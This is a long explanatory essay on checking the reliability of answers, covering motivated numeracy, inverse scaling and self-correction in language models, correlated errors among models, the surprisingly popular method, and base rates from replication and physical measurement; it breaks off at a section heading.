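Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 out of 298) and in 84% of those without it (107 out of 128), so the data support gun control. A hasty reader compares only 223 with 107 and concludes the opposite. Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels reversed, so for them the correct conclusion was that gun control increases crime.

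More numerate participants did better when the question was about skin cream or when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy gave no advantage when the right answer went against their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided. Kahan's explanation was that numerate people work out the proportions when they dislike the quick answer, but accept it when they like it.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the result. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand list one independent replication (in Australia), six studies that failed to find the effect and three with mixed results. Researchers sometimes disagree about what counts as finding it. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues report reproducing the effect among 746 western Europeans, but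 they found no greater polarisation among the highly numerate. Stagnaro and colleagues count that study as a failure. They class Persson, Andersson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists it among the studies that didn't find the effect.

Kahan and Peters replied that small samples of whoever was available couldn't settle the matter. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether one failed replication was a convincing test of the original claim. The objection is reasonable, since an effect that depends on both politics and numeracy takes many participants to detect.

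Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet it. They used a probability sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original study, and one of the original authors confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. They also published their plan in advance. Each participant answered a question about one of five topics, including gun control, health care and taxation. The questions used the same numbers as the original table.

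People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, and their advantage was almost the same whether the answer suited them (a slope of 0.111) or not (0.110). On gun control, the topic of the original study, political agreement made a difference of about 19 points among people below the median for numeracy and about 2 points among those above it. That is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference between the groups could have been chance. Taxation was the only topic with a pattern like Kahan's, and that result wasn't statistically significant either.

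This is much better evidence than the earlier small studies, and it makes motivated numeracy too uncertain to use as a general rule. It does not cast doubt on ordinary political bias. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) also report that, across many kinds of experiment, the size of people's myside bias had very little to do with their intelligence. So a numerate person is more likely than others to read a political table correctly, but she is about as partisan as they are, and her reading deserves more trust when it goes against her side than when it supports it.

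Evidence about opinions is harder to interpret. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes five waves of surveys of 1,267 US residents between February and July 2020, in which people with higher cognitive ability were more divided along political lines. This could be because one side was becoming more accurate, or because abler people follow the news and hear more of what their own side says. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with questions that had correct answers. They asked 1,114 people to interpret data about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy between Democrats and Republicans (*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*).

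### Larger language models

With AI models, researchers can vary ability more directly, for example by comparing small and large versions that a company trained in much the same way. Larger models usually do better. In 2022, researchers announced the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They offered up to $250,000 in prizes, including a grand prize of $100,000 that nobody won (McKenzie and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). Entrants submitted a set of questions, an argument that the task mattered, and charts showing how GPT-3 models of increasing size performed.

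In one winning task, models had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", because they had learned the proverb better and repeated it instead of following the instruction.

This is the Philadelphia problem again, in which a little knowledge makes answers worse and more knowledge makes them better. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) showed that on six of the eleven prize tasks, accuracy fell as models grew and then rose again as they grew further. A likely reason is that small models can't do the task or recognise the trap, medium-sized ones fall for it, and the largest can follow the instruction despite it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend on another prize task, which asks whether a bet was worth taking when a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win.

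When the researchers put one worked example in front of each question, every downward trend became flat or U-shaped. Adding written-out reasoning turned many of the U-shaped curves into steadily rising ones. However, the researchers had to write each example by hand to suit the task, so somebody had to know what the trap was. Inverse scaling with size mostly no longer describes these tasks, but it remains a useful warning that models can get worse with size before they get better.

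### Longer reasoning

Since late 2024, many leading models have produced a long chain of reasoning before answering, and users can often choose its length. Researchers can therefore run the check on a single model. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for tasks where accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering. The study counted a change in accuracy as a trend only if it exceeded 2% and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

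Ordinary arithmetic tests showed no such decline, and the old prize tasks showed very little. Longer reasoning evidently came with different mistakes than greater model size did, so the researchers built new tasks. In one, models are told that you have an apple and an orange, and that there is a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, then asked how many fruits you have. The answer is two, but some models that reasoned for longer tried to use the 61%. In another, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some gave less weight to study hours, which predicted grades well, and more to plausible but weaker predictors such as sleep.

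A model's training affects whether it gets worse in this way. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound recordings. Before training, longer reasoning made accuracy collapse, and standard training left it erratic. When the researchers rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, longer reasoning helped. They also penalised overlong reasoning, so their best version used only about 35 to 40 tokens, roughly a sentence or two, and reached 77.1% accuracy.

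Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, and the tasks in the first were designed to trip models up, so we can't use the results to estimate how often a 2026 model does worse by thinking for longer. In the more recent test by Hu and colleagues, with questions about pairs of similar scientists, three of the four models improved with more reasoning. Only Gemini, which made the fewest mistakes, got slightly worse. Longer reasoning can therefore still make answers worse, and anyone who relies on it for a particular kind of question would do well to try shorter reasoning too.

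### Asking a model to check its own answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers without telling them whether they were right. On a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. Very few of its original answers were wrong, so it had far more chances to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one.

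Some earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but in several of them the researchers used the answer key to stop the model revising once it was right, so it had no chance to spoil a correct answer. Feedback that a model can get without the answer key, such as the result of running its code or using a calculator, did help. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) summarises related work in which models couldn't reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases. Models could often fix a mistake when someone pointed it out, so the main difficulty seems to have been finding it.

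That result no longer holds for reasoning models as a group. Developers now train models to reconsider their steps. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1 had learned to stop and rework its calculations when the company rewarded it for correct final answers in mathematics and programming. Although the model gets no feedback while it answers a user, it received a great deal during training. There is less reason to expect a second look to help on questions whose answers could not be checked during training.

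### When the line misleads

This check requires knowing the right answers to at least some questions of the same kind. If we treat the answers that abler people prefer as correct, abler people will score better by construction, so the check can't show whether ability improves accuracy. The same problem arises when trained philosophers' judgements are used as the answer key for moral questions. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, explored a more careful use of abler people's preferences, in which a principle gains some support if people who understand it better are more inclined to follow it. They tested this idea by comparing more and less reflective people, and by giving participants arguments for and against the standard answers.

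A narrow range of ability can hide a real trend. Suppose that accuracy has a correlation of *r* with ability in the whole population, and that a university admits students whose ability varies only *u* times as much (in standard deviations). If the underlying relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among the students will be

$$r_{\text{students}}=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

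With *r* = 0.4 and *u* = 0.5, this comes to about 0.21. To have an 80% chance of detecting the trend, a researcher would need about 47 people from the general population or about 170 students. Stanovich and West tested students, so this is a fair worry about their results. It can't be the whole explanation, because students' ability did correlate with denominator neglect and belief bias. But a correlation of zero at a selective university is weaker evidence than the same result in a national sample.

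Small tests can also miss a real difference between more and less able reasoners. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%, a researcher needs almost 400 independent answers from each group, so a flat line based on 30 answers is hardly any evidence that ability makes no difference.

A flat line may also be the average of a rising one and a falling one. If accuracy rises with ability from 60% to 80% on half the questions and falls from 40% to 20% on the other half, overall accuracy stays at 50%. For latitude questions, it would make sense to plot pairs of cities on the same side of the Atlantic separately from pairs on opposite sides.

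The trend can also change direction beyond the tested range. Researchers who had stopped at mid-sized language models would have concluded that larger models do worse on the prize tasks, and they'd have been wrong about most of them. Accuracy can also rise and then fall, as it did when some models reasoned for too long. Detecting a change in direction requires testing at least three levels of ability, and the strongest should be close to the reasoner whose answer is in doubt. For example, a test on schoolchildren and undergraduates gives little idea of how a panel of professors will do.

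## Fourth check: what does agreement among reasoners show?

When nobody has an answer key, we can ask several people and see whether they agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence if their errors are independent.

Suppose ten advisers all answer yes to a question on which yes and no seemed equally likely, and each adviser is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, each yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 7/3, so the final odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If all ten copied the answer from one newspaper that is right 70% of the time, the odds are only 7 to 3, the same as for one adviser. If five copied that newspaper and five copied an unrelated, equally accurate one, the odds are about 5.4 to 1, the same as for two independent advisers.

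Usually we can't be sure whether advisers copied, and even a small chance that they did makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Say there is a 10% chance that all ten used the same newspaper and a 90% chance that they worked independently. Independent advisers of this quality would all be right only about 3% of the time, whereas copiers always agree. Unanimity is therefore evidence of copying, and the odds in favour of yes are only about 3 to 1.

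Errors can also be partly correlated. If *n* equally accurate advisers estimate a number, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, ten advisers count as 3.6 and a thousand count as just under five.

Advisers can make correlated errors without copying, for example by relying on the same misleading cue.

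### The surprisingly popular method

Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find the right answer even when most people are wrong. Each person answers a yes-or-no question and predicts what percentage of the others will say yes. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

Suppose 60% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and people predict on average that 70% will. "No" gets 40% of the votes when people expected only 30%, so the method selects "no", which is correct.

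To see why this might work, suppose people don't know whether Philadelphia is the capital, but do know how the vote would split if it were and if it weren't.

| | If Philadelphia is the capital | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 80% | 60% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | About 70% | About 70% |
| Majority answer | Yes | Yes |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Yes | No |

The predictions come from Bayes' rule. If everyone starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely and then consults their own memory, someone whose memory suggests yes gives yes a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. That person predicts a yes vote of 71%, a weighted average of 80% and 60%. Someone whose memory suggests no gives yes a probability of 33% and predicts a yes vote of 67%. The average prediction is about 70% whether or not Philadelphia is the capital. The majority says yes in both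 cases, but the yes vote exceeds the average prediction only if Philadelphia is the capital.

The general proof for two answers follows the same lines. Let *v* be the share of people who vote for the right answer, and *w* the share who would have voted for it if it had been wrong. A person who gives the right answer a probability of *p* will predict that its share is

$$pv+(1-p)w$$

People vote according to their evidence, so an answer gets more votes when it is right than when it is wrong, which means *w* is less than *v*. So nobody's prediction can be higher than *v*, and the average prediction is lower unless everyone is certain of the right answer.

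Prelec and colleagues make several assumptions to get this result:

- Everyone starts from the same background information and knows how votes would split in each case.
- Once the truth is fixed, each person's private evidence is independent of everyone else's.
- People answer honestly and calculate correctly.
- The number of people is unlimited.

The method can therefore handle shared information as long as people know that they share it. Everyone knows that Philadelphia is a big city, and knows that others know it, so their predictions already account for it. An unnoticed common influence is a bigger problem. If everyone had used the same misprinted atlas, there would be no informed minority to produce a surprising number of "no" votes. The proof shows only that the method gives the best answer based on the crowd's evidence, and that evidence can be misleading.

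Real respondents can depart from these assumptions without ruining the method. Some may predict the vote only for the case they think more likely, and the right answer will still get more votes than predicted. Others may have no idea what people think, and predict an even split. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurélien Baillon points out that if nobody knows anything useful about other people's opinions, the method just gives the majority's answer.

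A question with three or more options needs a more complicated calculation, because several answers can be more popular than predicted. This problem is bigger for rankings, since four items can be ordered in 24 ways. When Hosseini and colleagues adapted the method to rankings, they compared the items two at a time and asked people for only a simple prediction, such as which item most others would put first. In an experiment with 720 people on geography, films and artworks, this recovered the true rankings better than ordinary voting rules did.

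### How well the method has worked

Prelec and colleagues found that their method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On most general-knowledge questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, so the surprisingly popular answer was usually also the popular one.

On the art questions, the method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%. This offset the professionals' tendency to guess low prices.

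State capitals suit the method unusually well, because many people rely on the same cue and a minority know the answer. *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, by Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, used another group's answers to the same 50 statements about state capitals. The majority was wrong on 24 of them and the surprisingly popular method on fewer than ten. A rule that is easier to explain, trusting whichever side better predicts the group's average estimate, was wrong on only two. In a separate experiment with about 800 people, hearing which side had predicted the group better improved people's estimates more than hearing what the majority thought.

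It is less clear that the method helps with forecasts. In *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) applied it to a season of American football, using predictions from people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about the sport. The paper first reported 174 correct predictions out of 256. The *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"* fixed a coding error and lowered the figure to 170, slightly fewer than the same people's most common prediction for each game got right.

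The method can go wrong, as it did for one football game. People expected only 20% of the group to pick the Cleveland Browns over the Pittsburgh Steelers, but 22% did. That made the Browns the surprisingly popular choice, and they lost. The 22% may have been loyal fans, or just wrong. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec himself says that minorities can be badly mistaken, though people who know more can often tell what others don't know.

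*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three further tests, which compared the crowd's predictions with those of FiveThirtyEight, a website that publishes statistical forecasts. The table shows how many predictions were correct, with ties counting as half.

| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
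|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 116.5 | 111 | 134 |
| The same games, top scorers on a football quiz | 127.5 | 130 | 134 |
| 110 US elections, everyone | 87 | 88 | 95 |
| The same elections, self-described experts | 85 | 79 | 95 |
| The same elections, top scorers on a politics quiz | 87.5 | 91 | 95 |
| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 306.5 | 313 | 317 |

The method did slightly better than a majority vote among forecasters who had shown their knowledge on a quiz, and clearly worse among those who only claimed to be experts. This fits the theory, which relies on a minority who actually know more. But the gains are small, and Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. Perhaps few people had private knowledge of who would win, since nobody can know the result of next Sunday's game as surely as a person can know that Harrisburg is the capital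 of Pennsylvania.

### Asking several language models

A user can put the same question to a language model many times, or to several different models, and count the answers. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the final answer more accurate. They asked each of five openly available models, from three families, every question 25 times. They then pooled the answers in five ways: majority vote, choosing the most confident answer, weighting votes by confidence, weighting votes by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular method.

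None of the five ways consistently did better than a single answer. These are the results for 100 factual true/false questions when each model's answers were pooled separately:

| Model | Average single answer | Majority of 25 | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 75.9% |
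| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% |

With only 100 questions, each pooled score is uncertain by about 7 to 10 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed small gains. On common-sense questions, majority voting appeared to lower the scores of three of four models by 23 to 24 points each. These drops are oddly similar in size, and may have had more to do with how the researchers collected the answers than with voting.

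The researchers also wrote 100 questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended. Every way of pooling the answers scored close to 50%, but the single answers were also right only about half the time. The researchers describe the pooled scores as their clearest negative result, but this test can't show that correlated errors were to blame, because pooling coin tosses does no better than a single toss even if the tosses are independent.

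#### Shared wrong answers

The evidence from mathematics is stronger. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the models gave the same wrong answer to 53% of the questions that more than one of them got wrong. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, but a mathematics problem usually has many possible wrong answers, so models are unlikely to pick the same one by chance. The models may all be misled in the same way, as people are when they say that the frog takes 30 days to leave the well.

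Repeated answers from one model were no more varied. On MATH problems where a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of its mistakes. A higher temperature setting makes a model's choice of words more random, but raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer to the yes/no questions in only 2.9% of cases.

Two 2025 studies cited by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, found that when different models get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel and colleagues, found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable and as their training becomes more similar. Replacing a panel of weak models with strong ones should reduce the number of errors,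 but the remaining errors may be harder to spot by looking for disagreement.

#### Agreement about nothing

Models might agree because they know the same facts. To test this, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told models to choose A, B, C or D for each one. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. If two models each chose all four letters equally often, a correlation of 0.35 would mean they agreed about 51% of the time instead of 25%.

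This is good evidence that models share habits as well as knowledge, but how much these habits matter on real questions is less clear. For example, two models might both tend to pick a letter that appears in the string, but that would be little evidence about whether they make the same mistakes in history or medicine.

#### Predicting the crowd without knowing the truth

The models' predictions of how the others would vote closely followed the actual vote, but their confidence in their own answers was only weakly related to accuracy.

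This is a problem for the surprisingly popular method, which needs a minority who know both the right answer and why others will miss it. It is also a problem for Zhang and colleagues' rule, which works only if those who predict the group better also tend to be right about the question. A model can predict that most others will say Philadelphia because it would give that answer itself. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest instead using such predictions as a warning to run a search or refer the question to someone else when models are likely to share an error.

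Their most striking result needs a caution. They used 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and the models' single answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time. *Reversing* the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. But the exam's creators had selected questions because earlier models failed them. On yes/no questions, that kind of selection tends to push similar models' scores below 50% and makes any rule that reverses their answers look good. Stronger models now score far higher on the exam, so these results are a poor guide to how often current models agree on a wrong answer. (An appendix to the study says that the surprisingly popular method produced large gains on these questions, but the reported scores don't show any.)

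#### When more answers do help

Asking many times is much more useful if there is a verifier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of 25 attempts works is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%, and a software test can pick out a working one. A majority vote would almost certainly choose a wrong answer if the failed attempts tended to fail in the same way. Even a verifier can't help if every attempt makes the same mistake, because there is no correct answer to pick out.

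### What to look for in practice

Someone deciding how much weight to give an agreement can trace each adviser's answer back to its original source and check whether any advisers share one. Six news reports that quote the same press release count as one source. It also helps to ask which advisers would have noticed if the source were wrong. An adviser who checked the claim against separate records adds much more than one who only found the source convincing.

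It is hard to tell whether language models reached an answer independently, because companies train different models on much of the same text. If five models answer from memory, their agreement may be closer to one independent opinion than to five. It is usually better to have one model look up the original document and another run a calculation, because each then adds information that the first answer didn't use.

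Agreement between different methods can be even stronger evidence than agreement between different people. Suppose three historians date a manuscript to the 12th century from its handwriting. If they all learned from a handbook that dates this style too early, they will all be wrong. A radiocarbon test of the parchment can also be wrong, but its errors would not come from the handbook. If it also points to the 12th century, that is stronger evidence than a fourth historian's opinion. But if the laboratory repeats its measurements until they match the historians' date, the result adds no independent evidence.

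Disagreement can also be useful, especially when a well-informed minority can explain the majority's mistake. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can predict that most people will say Philadelphia because of its size. People who say Philadelphia usually expect everyone to agree, and have no comparable explanation for why anyone would answer differently.

The minority should be able to point to something that others can check, such as an official list of state capitals. It is also a good sign if people change their minds when they see it. Explaining why the majority is mistaken isn't enough, since conspiracy theorists can do that too.

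A small panel can't use the surprisingly popular method reliably. With ten people, one vote moves the result by 10 percentage points, as much as the gap between the vote and the prediction in the Philadelphia example. But before anyone speaks, the members can still write down their answers, their reasons and what they expect the others to say. If nine write "Philadelphia, because it's the biggest city" and one writes "Harrisburg, but most of you will say Philadelphia", the sensible next step is to check whether Harrisburg is the capital.

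## Fifth check: how often have confident answers of this kind been overturned?

Experts have often agreed on an answer, with good reasons, and later changed their minds. The fifth check is to take older questions of the same kind, count the answers that people held with similar confidence, and work out what share later research rejected. This base rate is a starting estimate of how likely the present answer is to be wrong.

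The estimate depends on the class. In 2015 a large group of psychologists, the Open Science Collaboration, reported its attempt to repeat 100 experiments from leading psychology journals. Of the 97 that had originally found an effect, 35 produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction the second time. Suppose a reader wants to judge another finding from those journals, in social psychology, with an original p-value of 0.045. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.) She has several rates to choose from:

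| Class of finding | Number repeated | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97 | 36% |
| Cognitive psychology | 42 | 50% |
| Social psychology | 55 | 25% |
| Original p-value below 0.001 | 32 | 63% |
| Original p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 | 11 | 18% |

A narrow class resembles the question more closely but contains fewer cases. With 2 successes in 11, the true rate for findings with p-values just under 0.05 could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. As a compromise, the reader can count the broad class as a few extra cases. If she adds ten findings at the overall rate, of which 3.6 replicated, her estimate is (2 + 3.6)/(11 + 10), or 27%. Adding five or twenty findings would give 24% or 30%, so the exact weight matters little here. Picking the class before she sees the rates matters more, since otherwise she can pick the one that suits her.

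The estimate also depends on what counts as overturning an answer, since a small experiment can easily fail to confirm a result without contradicting it. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared the sizes of the original and repeated effects for 87 of the same psychology experiments. Only 31% of the pairs differed by more than twice the standard uncertainty, which is the typical error implied by their reported precision.

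### Physical constants

Physicists publish constants such as the speed of light with a margin of error, so later measurements can show whether the margin was wide enough. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. If the old margins had been right and the errors were normally distributed, this would have happened about 2% of the time. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that it happened between about 10% and 40% of the time.

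In 1961, the recommended value for the mass of the electron was 0.510976 MeV, with a standard error of 0.000007. By 1990 it was 0.510999 MeV, more than three standard errors higher. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared 340 pairs of old and new values from nuclear and particle physics and found that 15% to 30% of the old values were off by more than two standard errors, when only 5% should have been. He had already excluded values that were off by ten or more standard errors as probable blunders.

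Bailey later looked at 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared measurements of the same quantity with each other.

| Kind of measurement | Pairs more than 2 standard uncertainties apart | More than 5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from normally distributed errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
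| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

The importance of the constants evidently didn't make their measurements reliable, though much of their poor record seems to come from Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure. Reliability also depends on the kind of measurement. Six leading national laboratories rarely disagreed badly about physical standards such as length and mass, but they often did about chemical analyses, such as the amount of mercury in salmon. A laboratory's record on the particular task is therefore a better guide than its reputation, as was also true of auditors.

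Newer measurements aren't necessarily safer. *Hubble tensions* (2022) examined 163 published values for the rate at which the universe is expanding. Many values from after 2000 are more than 2.8 stated standard deviations from the overall average, although accurate margins would put only about one of the 163 that far out. (This treats the average as the true value, which cosmologists dispute.)

#### When the speed of light was too low

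In the 1930s, physicists converged on a value for the speed of light that was about 17 kilometres per second too low. Isaac, in *Escape from Zanzibar*, traces the error to a measurement of 299,774 km/s that was much more precise than earlier ones. Others then got almost the same figure by different methods. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge combined the results into a recommended value of 299,776, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, which differs from Birge's by four times his stated margin.

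Agreement between different methods is normally strong evidence, but here everyone knew what answer to expect. Birge later noted that eight results, by six investigators using four methods, had agreed about twice as closely as their margins of error implied. He suspected that investigators look for faults in their equipment while their result is far from the accepted value, and stop looking when it comes close. Part of the correction came from wartime engineers who used radar to guide aircraft. They found that the official speed produced consistent errors in distance, and that using a higher speed removed most of them.

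Anyone could have noticed in 1942 that the results agreed too well. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes similarly close agreement among measurements comparing two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. If all the calibrations were correct, the ratio had to be one. Given their margins of error, the reported ratios had only a 1 in 200 chance of clustering so tightly around one. Bailey also found that physics measurements published close together in time agree better with each other.

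#### Wider margins

Shlyakhter recommends widening stated margins according to how far off past values in the same field turned out to be. A physicist who trusts her standard error and assumes a normal distribution would go 1.96 standard errors in each direction to include the true value 95% of the time. She should go 3.8, according to the curve Shlyakhter fitted to past measurements. National population projections and forecasts of American energy use have been much less reliable, and his formula implies going about eight standard errors for them. That figure depends on his assumption that forecasters meant their "low" and "high" estimates to cover 68% of outcomes.

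Isaac agrees with the international guidelines on measurement, which reject adding a large arbitrary amount to the margin of error to cover unknown errors. The objection is weaker when the amount is calculated from past errors. But a wider margin doesn't show whether the true value is higher or lower, so it can't replace looking for the mistake.

Birge's figure for the speed of light was wrong by only 0.006%. Physicists later found that his margin of error was too small, but his figure is still accurate to four digits.

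### Ioannidis's formula for positive findings

For many kinds of research, nobody has gone back to count how many findings survived. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that the share can be estimated from how researchers in a field work. Let *R* be the ratio of real to non-existent relationships among those that they test. Let 1 − β be the *power* of a study, its chance of detecting a relationship that is real, and α its chance of a positive result when there is nothing to find. The probability that a positive finding is true is then

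$$\text{PPV}=\frac{(1-\beta)R}{R-\beta R+\alpha}$$

PPV stands for positive predictive value. Suppose researchers test 1,100 possible links between foods and diseases, of which 100 are real, so *R* is 0.1. With a power of 80% and an α of 5%, they will detect 80 of the real links and report 50 of the 1,000 false ones. A positive finding is true 80 times out of 130, or 62%. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a simpler method, which is to multiply the odds before the study by (1 − β)/α. Here that is 0.1 × 16, which gives odds of 1.6 to 1, or 62% again.

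Ioannidis then adds bias, *u*, which is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive, for instance because they tried several analyses and published the best one. If *u* is 0.3, researchers will also report 6 of the 20 real links they had missed and 285 of the 950 false links that had correctly tested negative. Only 86 of the 421 positive findings, or about 20%, are then true.

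From this model he derives six features of fields whose findings are less likely to be true:

- The studies are small.
- The effects are small.
- Researchers test many relationships and have little reason to expect any particular one.
- Researchers have a lot of freedom in how they design studies, define outcomes and analyse data.
- Researchers have money or strong opinions at stake.
- Many teams are competing on the same question.

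#### Does the formula prove the title?

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but consider Ioannidis's proof partly circular. In his examples, findings end up more likely true than false only in the kinds of study to which he gave at least an even chance beforehand. They blame two assumptions. The calculations treat every significant result alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.05. The bias term also greatly weakens the evidence from any study, however good the study is otherwise.

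The food example shows how strong this second assumption is. With *u* still at 0.3, even a study large enough to eliminate chance errors would report every real link and 30% of the false ones. A positive finding would then be true only 25% of the time, and more data could not raise that figure.

Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that his equations accept any p-value, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He added that, even without bias, findings from most studies that are neither randomised nor large are probably more often false than true. Whether they are depends on *R*, which nobody knows for most fields. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out that the model also simplifies by treating every hypothesis as either true or false,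 whereas real effects come in all sizes. The claim that most published findings are false is therefore a plausible guess for some fields, but the formula doesn't prove it.

Goodman and Greenland also reject the claim about competing teams. Suppose ten unbiased teams each test all 1,100 links, of which 100 are real. They will produce 800 true positive results and 500 false ones, so a positive result is still true 62% of the time. But at least one team will report a positive result for nearly all of the real links and for about 400 of the 1,000 false ones. Someone who knows only that at least one team has found a link should therefore put its chance of being real at about 20%. Both figures are right, but the 62% applies to individual positive results and the 20% to links that at least one team has reported. A reader who finds out how many teams tested a link and what the others found doesn't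 have to rely on the 20% figure.

In genetics, an actual count was about as bad as Ioannidis feared. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of 166 links studied at least three times, only six (about 4%) replicated consistently. Geneticists have since adopted a far stricter threshold for significance, and findings that pass it have held up much better, so 4% would be a poor base rate for a genetic study today.

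### Can researchers forecast which findings will replicate?

A low replication rate is more useful if someone can tell which findings will fail. In several projects, researchers traded on a prediction market before other teams repeated a set of studies. Each contract paid a fixed sum if a particular finding replicated, so a price of 30% of that sum roughly meant that traders gave the finding a 30% chance of replicating. A prediction counted as correct if the price was above 50% for a finding that replicated or below 50% for one that didn't.

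| Studies repeated | Findings | Replicated | Market right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 41 | 16 | 71% |
| Laboratory economics (2016) | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 | 13 | 86% |
| Psychology, repeated in many laboratories (2019) | 24 | 11 | 75% |

When Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled 103 of these findings in 2021, the markets had correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate in about 73% of cases. Surveys that asked researchers for their estimates had been right about two thirds of the time. About half of the findings replicated, so giving the same answer every time would have been right about half the time.

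The traders were sometimes too optimistic. In the economics project, they gave every finding a better than 50% chance of replicating, so they missed all seven failures. Across the four projects, though, findings with higher prices replicated more often, so someone with time to check only a few could have started with those with the lowest prices.

A statistical model can do nearly as well using a few visible features of a study. In 2019 Adam Altmejd and colleagues trained models on earlier replications, using facts such as the size of the original sample, the size of the effect, and whether the claim was about a simple effect or about how one factor changes the effect of another. The models correctly predicted the outcome for 15 of the 21 social science findings (71%), three fewer than the market. Claims about how one factor changes the effect of another replicate less often. In the 2015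 psychology project, 22% of them replicated, compared with 47% of simple effects.

Language models are harder to test on these studies. The best-known failures got a lot of press coverage, so a model may reproduce the result from its training data instead of forecasting it. A fair test needs replications whose results appeared after the training data ended.

### What discarded theories suggest about current ones

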